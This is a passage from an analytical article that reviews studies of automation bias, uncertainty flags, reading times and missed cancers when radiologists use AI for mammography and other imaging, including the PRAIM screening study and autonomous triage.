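False prompts did less harm. Readers recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women with false prompts than they had without AI, and Hall concludes that they handled these prompts well. But the median reader still recalled eight or nine of the 14, a specificity of 39%.

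The scores beside the prompts may explain why false prompts seemed to help. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading without AI. Lunit outlined three regions on it, with low scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers marked anything after seeing the outlines and scores. A reader who was already worried about a spot could have been reassured by a score of 35.

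Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity too. Their recalls fell more for the missed cancers (32 points) than for the healthy women with false prompts (18 points), so the AI's marks probably affected their decisions as well. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that Lunit marked would be a better test, but it is not in the abstract.

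The mix of cases also made it unusually risky to trust a blank image. If none of the 14 missed cancers had a mark elsewhere on the image, 14 of the 20 blank cases were cancers. In a screening clinic, nearly all blank cases would be healthy, so a reader who checked them less carefully would rarely be wrong.

Taib's team advises vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on cases with none. These goals conflict if the vendor can only lower the threshold, since that adds prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one vendor's software on readers with little experience of AI.

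### An earlier warning from 2004

Researchers had seen a similar drop more than 20 years earlier, with software that placed simple marks on suspicious areas. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which such marks made no significant difference to readers' average sensitivity or specificity. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases that included 20 such cancers.

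Twenty readers saw these cases with the software's marks on a paper printout. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to read the same cases without the marks.

| Share read correctly | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 21% | 46% |
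| Healthy women with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women without marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, even to senior readers who knew where to look. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the software and 54% when they didn't.

This comparison is weaker than the one in Nottingham because the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups and only five unmarked cancers remained. The group without the software also recalled more healthy women, and its detection rate was nine points higher for the cancers that the software marked correctly, so its members may simply have been more willing to recall. If that willingness added nine points for every type of cancer, the missing marks would explain about 12 points of the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers.

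The readers' past experience had given them reason to trust unmarked cases. All 20 had taken part in the original trial, where each set of 60 cases included six to 11 unmarked cases from healthy women but only one or two unmarked cancers. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues had deliberately made the change hard to notice. Five of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire thought the software was more useful than before because it produced fewer distracting marks.

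### Wrong advice and experience

Wrong advice can mislead even more when the AI states it outright. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), using BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists saw no indication of how sure the AI was.

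According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience gave some protection, but the Nottingham readers had many years of experience and still missed most of the cancers the AI left unmarked.

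Experience may protect radiologists better against false alarms than against false reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the others to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high. Radiologists can check a false alarm by looking at the spot that caused it, but they have no particular spot to check when the AI marks nothing.

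In an experiment by Pesapane's team, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, junior readers made biased decisions on 41.7% of cases when given falsified AI advice, and on 20.0% when they also had heatmaps. Heatmaps are unlikely to help as much with a cancer that the AI has not detected.

Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that showing an AI's confidence could protect against automation bias, though it is less likely to help when the AI is wrong but reports high confidence.

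### When readers move towards the AI's threshold

AI can also change how willing radiologists are to recall women overall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found signs of this in 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Two radiologists read each mammogram, first without AI and later with Lunit. Lunit showed them its highest score for each breast, outlines around regions scoring at least 10, and an overall result, which was positive at scores of 40 or more. It did not flag uncertainty, so the closest equivalent to an unflagged error is a negative result for a woman with cancer.

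| Before the radiologists conferred | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |
| Original screening, without AI | 64% | 96% |

With the AI, the study radiologists' sensitivity and specificity both moved closer to the AI's. After discussing the suspicious cases, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

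Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in threshold from a kind of automation bias that increases every type of error. The shift might even have helped the original screening radiologists find more cancers, since they had the same specificity as the AI and slightly lower sensitivity. The loss in the experiment may have occurred only because the many cancers in the set had made readers unusually ready to recall. The experiment involved only three radiologists, two of whom co-wrote the paper.

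### Never seeing a cancer, or seeing it and dismissing it

*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* explains that readers miss some cancers because they never look at them and others because they notice something abnormal and dismiss it. An AI that marks nothing could contribute to both errors, by leading readers to stop searching early or to dismiss a faint shadow they were unsure about. Asking readers to examine the image before they see the AI's output could prevent either error, but reminding them to search the whole image would help only with the first.

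Taib told Hall that the eye-tracking results pointed to reduced search effort and fewer pauses. The change seems too small to fully explain the missed cancers. Over a 25-second reading, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means going from about 12 fixations to 11, yet the median reader missed nearly half of the cancers found without AI. The rate also covers the whole search, so it cannot show whether a reader looked at the cancer.

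An earlier eye-tracking study by Jesse Gommers, Verboom and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that AI simply cuts the search short. With AI, radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that they covered about as much of the image as they did without AI. They might still have looked less thoroughly at the images on which the AI was wrong.

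The 758 mammograms offer some evidence that radiologists noticed signs and then dismissed them. Radiologists seldom abandoned strong suspicions after seeing the AI's output. The more experienced reader changed 48% of positive readings in the least suspicious category to negative, but none in the most suspicious one. The radiologists who shared the other reader's role abandoned 29% of their positive readings when the sign was a distortion in the breast's structure, compared with 8% when it was calcifications. They may have noticed the fainter signs again but decided against recalling the woman because of the AI's output.

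However, a faint sign is also easier to overlook in a quick search, and the average time to read a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds. Without eye-tracking, nobody can say which explanation is right.

Alberdi and colleagues suspected both failures. They had told readers to examine the films before the printout, so readers who followed the instructions had already searched the image when they saw that the printout was blank. In the original trial, readers who were unsure about a healthy woman without the software also moved closer to "no recall" when they used it. That shift looks more like reassurance about something they had seen than the result of an unfinished search.

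Measuring how long each reader looks at each missed cancer would show whether using AI changes the reader's search or judgement. If readers with AI never look at the cancer, they have cut the search short. If they look at it for as long as they did without AI but no longer recall the woman for further tests, they have changed their judgement.

### An experiment on the effect of flags

None of these experiments compared AI with flags to AI without them. Flags on uncertain cases could make readers trust the AI more on the remaining ones, or trust it less by regularly reminding them that it makes mistakes. Readers with limited time might also spend less of it on unflagged cases and more on flagged ones, even if their trust in the AI stayed the same.

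To find out whether flags on uncertain cases make readers less likely to catch the AI's confident errors, researchers would have to compare randomly assigned groups of readers. One group would read a set of mammograms with ordinary AI output, and a second would read the same set with the same output plus flags on the uncertain cases. The cancers that the AI had confidently missed would look identical on both groups' screens, so if the second group caught fewer of them, the difference could come only from the flags on other cases. A third group reading without AI would show how hard those cancers were to find.

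Testing this would not take many readers if the effect is large. Suppose that readers without flags correct 40% of confident errors. In the earlier invented break-even example, flags lost their benefit if that rate fell to about 20%. Detecting such a fall with 80% probability would take about 83 readings of cancers the AI missed per group, or six readers who each saw 14. Detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350 readings, or 25 readers per group. The real numbers would be higher, because readings by the same person or of the same cancer tend to be alike.

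A realistic error rate is harder to achieve. Readers can learn to rely on unflagged cases only if the AI is nearly always right about them, and they would soon stop relying on them if the list were packed with confident errors. Verboom's AI missed an estimated 1.4 or so cancers per 1,000 examinations it marked certain, so a reader would have to go through 10,000 of those examinations to see about 14 misses. Researchers could compromise by letting readers work through a long run of ordinary cases before the first error, or by inserting a few test cases into routine work, as one study of cancer prevalence did.

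### The closest clinical studies

No published study of clinicians appears to have reported whether readers miss more cancers in unflagged cases when the AI puts warnings on others. Kim's three-zone mammography study could not settle this even if Hall gave results for each zone, because any extra missed cancers in the rule-out zone could have come from the AI's assurance on those cases rather than its warnings on others.

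A 2025 randomised trial comes closer, though it studied pharmacists rather than mammography readers. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues had 30 pharmacists check whether the pills in photographs matched the prescription. The AI did not flag uncertain cases for either group. Half the pharmacists saw only its yes-or-no checks, and the other half also saw a histogram of its predicted probabilities on every case.

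When the AI approved the wrong pills, pharmacists rejected them 83.3% of the time with the histogram (25 of 30 decisions) and 76.7% without it (23 of 30). Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected against bad advice, but each pharmacist saw only two such errors, so the difference is just two decisions. Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster on these cases. The analysis doesn't separate errors where the AI looked certain from those where it looked doubtful, so it cannot show whether a confident histogram made pharmacists less careful.

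*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) is the best match. It gives a fuller account of the experiment, described earlier, that withheld unreliable predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The participants were 259 physicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it, estimating the probability of each of the three conditions and choosing treatments.

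For the last six patients, one randomly chosen group of physicians saw every prediction. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that the researchers had selected as unreliable, so the message both flagged the case and withheld the model's answer. These physicians had to show that they understood the message before they could continue.

On the conditions with unreliable predictions, physicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the predictions and 64% when they saw the message telling them to decide for themselves. The 95% confidence intervals extended about ten points on either side, so the recovery is uncertain. The message also changed the kinds of errors physicians made. They became less likely to diagnose disease, missing 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than without AI.

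The experiment also provides most of what is needed for the missing comparison. Both groups saw the other 107 predictions, roughly ten of which were wrong. One group of physicians saw every prediction the AI made, while the other had first learned that the AI would defer when it was unreliable. If that message made physicians trust the remaining predictions more, the second group should have corrected fewer of the errors.

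Jabbour and colleagues focused on the withheld predictions and did not make this comparison. If the errors were spread evenly across patients, each group should include about 165 readings of them. That would be enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points in the correction rate, but not a smaller difference that could still matter to patients.

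## Reading time on normal, suspicious and inconclusive AI results

Few hospitals could repeat the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, but many can record how long a radiologist spends on each image. These records show that radiologists read faster when the AI calls a case normal, but there is little sign that they slow down when it is unsure. Reading time alone cannot show whether the faster readings are safe. In the German screening programme, radiologists who could see the AI's "normal" tags found fewer cancers among the tagged examinations than radiologists who could not. The tags may not have caused the difference, which is much smaller than the number of cancers found after the same AI's warnings.

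### Head CT scans labelled "inconclusive"

In *Faster and Better*, Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2022) had four neuroradiologists in Munich read 80 head CT scans, half of them normal, once with AI and once without. The two rounds were four weeks apart, and two of the readers started with the AI. The software had learned the normal range of brain density from 191 healthy scans and scored each new scan by how much of the brain fell outside that range.

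Readers saw a green "normal" label, a white "inconclusive" label, or a red "pathological" label with the abnormal areas highlighted. The white label is close to an uncertainty flag, but it also replaces the AI's answer.

Reporting time on normal scans fell from 59.6 seconds without AI to 46.3 seconds with it. But the AI had labelled only 20 of these 40 scans "normal" and the other 20 "inconclusive". Finck and colleagues give separate times for the inconclusive scans, so the times in the first row below can be calculated from the two averages.

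| AI's label | Scans | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 62.9 s | 37.1 s |
| Inconclusive | 20 | 56.3 s | 55.5 s |
| Pathological | 40 | 70.3 s | 63.3 s |

The "normal" label cut reading time by about 41%, while the "inconclusive" label hardly changed it. Readers spent about as long on inconclusive scans without AI as with it. So although they spent 18 seconds longer on inconclusive scans than on scans labelled normal when using AI, this gap isn't evidence that the "inconclusive" label prompted extra scrutiny. The published *p*-value for the comparison with and without AI (0.76) implies a margin of error of roughly five seconds either way, which rules out a large increase in reading time but not a small one.

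A flag that keeps readers at their usual level of care can still be useful, because it stops them from hurrying when the AI is unreliable. But those readers will probably find only what they would have found without the AI.

With AI, accuracy rose from 309 to 317 correct readings out of 320. Finck and colleagues do not report accuracy for each label. However, readers with AI identified all 40 pathological scans as abnormal and made only three errors, all false alarms, so they were right on at least 77 of the 80 readings of inconclusive scans (96%). Without AI, they made ten false alarms and missed one stroke. We can't tell how many of the ten were on inconclusive scans, so we don't know whether the label improved accuracy on those scans.

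The study also could not have detected complacency, because every "normal" and "pathological" label was correct and every inconclusive scan was normal. Finck and colleagues write that the AI's perfect record weakens the argument that a poor AI might bias readers, but the study could not test how readers handle errors when the AI made none. The perfect record is also limited evidence of accuracy, since an AI that recognised only 93% of abnormal scans would still get 40 out of 40 about 5% of the time. Four of the researchers worked for DeepC, the company that owns the software.

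### Chest X-rays in routine work

Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 South Korean radiologists during four months of ordinary work. They could see the AI's output for two of those months, and the hospital's software hid it for the other two. The AI outlined suspected abnormalities and gave each a score from 0 to 100%, with 15% as the cut-off for reporting one, but it did not flag uncertainty.

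| AI's result | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| Any abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |
| All 18,680 X-rays | 14.8 s | 13.3 s |

As in the head CT study, radiologists saved time when the AI found nothing. They took longer on X-rays with higher abnormality scores, even when they couldn't see the scores. Without AI, they spent about five seconds longer on an X-ray with a score of 90% than on one with a score of 10%. With AI, the difference was about seven seconds, so only the extra two seconds can be an effect of seeing the AI's output.

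Those two seconds may not reflect closer scrutiny either. The measured time included writing the report, and a radiologist who sees three outlined abnormalities has more to describe. A high score also means that the AI is fairly sure something is wrong, so cases with middling scores are the nearest equivalent to flagged cases. Shin and colleagues fitted a straight line through all the scores, which cannot show whether radiologists spent longer on cases with middling scores.

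The mix of X-rays also differed between the two periods. The AI found no abnormality on 62.6% of X-rays when radiologists could see its output and on 55.5% when they could not. Shin and colleagues suspect that radiologists used the scores in their worklist to pick easy cases. If the mix had stayed the same, the overall saving in reading time would have been about a third smaller. This problem is less likely to affect the comparisons within the first two rows of the table.

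The researchers also excluded 2,472 unusually long readings, 12% of the original total, using a cut-off of 51 seconds. Many were probably interrupted, but some could have been the cases that radiologists examined most closely.

Nobody measured accuracy, so the 2.2 seconds saved on apparently normal X-rays could otherwise have gone to wasted effort or to useful checking. The saving may not occur everywhere. Shin and colleagues cite a study that used the same software on X-rays from health check-ups, where the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI. In that study, radiologists took longer over normal X-rays and less time over abnormal ones.

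### PRAIM and the 16-second mammogram

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, is large enough to compare cancers as well as reading times. It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and each could choose the AI viewer or ordinary software. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist submitted a report through the AI viewer. In 152,970 of these cases, the other radiologist worked without AI.

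In this system, a missing "normal" tag usually means the AI's result was inconclusive, so untagged examinations are equivalent to flagged cases. The exceptions are examinations the AI rated suspicious with high confidence. The radiologist first read these without help. The system showed a warning and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist was about to pass the examination as normal.

| AI's assessment | Share of AI group | Median reading time |
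|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal (tag) | 59.4% | 16 s |
| Uncertain (no tag) | about 39% | 30 s |
| Confidently suspicious (possible warning) | 1.5% | 99 s |

These times come only from radiologists using the AI viewer, because the researchers had no way to time the control group. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the head CT one, which timed readers only when they used AI. The 14-second gap between tagged and untagged examinations could mean that radiologists rushed the tagged ones, took extra care over the untagged ones, or found the tagged ones easier.

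The chest X-ray study gives a rough idea of how much of the time difference comes from easier cases. With the AI's output hidden, radiologists read X-rays without an AI-detected abnormality 5.4 seconds faster than those with one. With the output visible, the gap was 7.8 seconds, so about two-thirds of it was not due to seeing the AI's output. If the same proportion held for mammograms, the tag would account for only four or five of the 14 seconds.

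The 99-second figure is even harder to interpret because it covers cases in which the radiologist had to mark a finding and others in which a warning prompted a second look.

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They adjusted these estimates for which radiologists read each examination and whether the AI had classed it as normal. Recalls did not rise, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. However, about 60% of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which might never have harmed some of the women.

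The warnings probably account for much of the increase. They appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of them (48%). This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive. About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

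Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's result sometimes act on that result, although in Fogliato's study, veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. PRAIM's warnings may have worked better because they appeared only when the AI was very sure, and because radiologists had to accept or reject each one. PRAIM's evidence concerns warnings of a probable cancer, so it does not show that a message saying "the AI is unsure" would have the same effect.

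### Cancers among the examinations tagged normal

The AI classified every woman's examination, including those in the control group. This makes it possible to compare what happened to examinations it labeled normal when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer and when neither did.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
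| Discussed at a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsied, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The ratio of the two rates is 0.55, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 1.00, so chance could explain the difference, but only barely. These figures don't include the adjustments that Eisemann and colleagues made to their main results.

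One possible explanation is complacency, since radiologists who trust the tag may pass over a faint sign that they would otherwise have reported. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that this automation bias could be useful, because the tag may discourage radiologists from recalling healthy women. The same bias could also discourage them from recalling a woman with cancer.

The rest of the table suggests that the radiologists were not complacent. Complacent radiologists would probably have sent fewer tagged examinations to the consensus conference, but the rates were almost the same, and the AI group recalled slightly more women. Radiologists in the AI group may have noticed as many doubtful signs but been less likely to pick out the cancers, though it is hard to see why a tag would cause that.

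How radiologists chose their software is another possible explanation. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer, where a separate list presented them one after another, and then switched to ordinary software for the rest. For part of the study, the AI viewer also could not enlarge all four images at once. Radiologists who noticed something odd on a tagged examination might have switched software for a closer look, which could have moved some cancers into the control group. But if this had happened often, the AI group should also have had fewer consensus conferences.

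Even if the tags caused the whole shortfall, the AI would still have increased the number of cancers found. The loss would be about 16 cancers among 260,739 women, compared with 204 diagnosed after warnings. That matters for deciding whether to use the system, but a hospital need not accept the loss, because it could keep the warnings and remove the tags.

### Efficiency or complacency

The 16-second median doesn't show whether radiologists who read tagged examinations faster are being efficient or complacent. That depends on whether they still correct the AI's confident errors at the same rate.

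The efficiency case for reading tagged examinations quickly is strong because so few contain a cancer that anyone finds. In the AI group, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,745 tagged examinations. One radiologist would need about 84 hours to read that many at the mean reading time of 39 seconds, though a few very long readings put this mean well above the median. Finding the 20 cancers also involved 1,905 recalls, or 95 per cancer, compared with about seven per cancer in the AI group as a whole. Spending a few more seconds on each tagged examination would be the best use of radiologists' time only if it helped them find many more cancers.

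But a careful reader can see some of the AI's confident errors. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a later version of the same AI on old Norwegian examinations, which radiologists had read without it. When the AI was set to class 70% of examinations as normal, that 70% included 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had given a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5. In another 40, one radiologist had seen nothing suspicious and the other had given a score of only 2, "probably benign". Cancers like these 40 would be the easiest to miss if a tag reassured the one radiologist who had noticed something.

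Reading time is a poor guide to whether that happens. A radiologist can dismiss a faint shadow as quickly as report it, and the Nottingham readers missed many more cancers with AI even though their eye movements hardly changed. The clinicians who took longer over low-confidence breast ultrasounds were not clearly more accurate as a result.

### What interval cancers can reveal

PRAIM's published results do not include the cancers that radiologists missed on tagged examinations. Some will have come to light as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening had not detected and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Eisemann and colleagues planned to analyse PRAIM's interval cancers after two to three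 years of follow-up, but do not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. The same follow-up should show how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were about real cancers.

Interval cancers on tagged examinations would not by themselves be evidence of complacency, because radiologists also miss such cancers without tags. In the Norwegian data, where radiologists saw no tags, the AI's "normal" group contained 342 of 1,812 interval cancers when it covered half of all examinations, and 625 when it covered 70%. At those rates, PRAIM's AI group would have roughly 105 to 135 interval cancers among its tagged examinations even if the tags had no effect.

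Researchers need to compare interval cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations in the AI and control groups, but PRAIM is probably too small for a simple count to show whether the AI group has more. If all 16 "missing" cancers turned up as interval cancers, they would raise the expected number by about 13%, while the study could reliably detect only an increase of around 50%. Some missed cancers would instead be found at the next screening round, so researchers need to count those too.

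Reviewing the original mammograms would make the comparison more precise, because many interval cancers could not have been seen at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found no visible sign of cancer on 82 of 119 Swiss screening mammograms taken before an interval cancer, and classed the other 37 (31%) as potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers and judged that eight were clear misses and another ten had shown slight but significant signs.

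PRAIM's researchers could have radiologists review the tagged examinations of women who later developed cancer, mixed with those of healthy women, without knowing which were which. A higher rate of missed visible cancers in the AI group would point to complacency, while equal rates would make the time saved look more like efficiency. But 16 extra misses might be too few to show up clearly, and a difference could still come from how radiologists chose their software. A trial that randomized whether readers saw the "normal" tag, and timed both groups, would avoid the second problem.

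The best randomised evidence is from MASAI, a trial in which the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two and highlighted suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women with AI (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 without it (1.76 per 1,000). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it is reassuring that interval cancers did not clearly increase when low-risk mammograms got half as many readings. The total could still include more interval cancers after low-risk mammograms, offset by fewer after high-risk ones. It is also little evidence of how carefully the remaining radiologist read.

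### Removing the reader from tagged examinations

Some screening programmes may soon avoid complacency by having no radiologist read the tagged examinations. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that Vara, the company behind PRAIM's AI, has European certification for this use, subject to national guidelines. Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* reports that the existing system covers more than half of Germany's national screening programme.

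Eisemann and colleagues simulated this arrangement by treating every tagged examination as normal. Cancer detection was 16.7% higher and recalls were 15.0% lower than in the control group. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher than in the control group. In the Norwegian data, leaving 70% of examinations unread would have lowered sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes another Norwegian simulation, on three-dimensional mammograms, in which AI triage cut the reading volume by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

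Those losses are modest, and complacency over tagged examinations could not cause larger ones, because even a careless reader finds at least as many cancers as no reader. But without a reader, the AI's confident errors take longer to discover. Vara says it monitors daily performance signals and returns a site to full reading if they move outside set limits. A cancer missed on an unread mammogram will not appear in those signals until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening.
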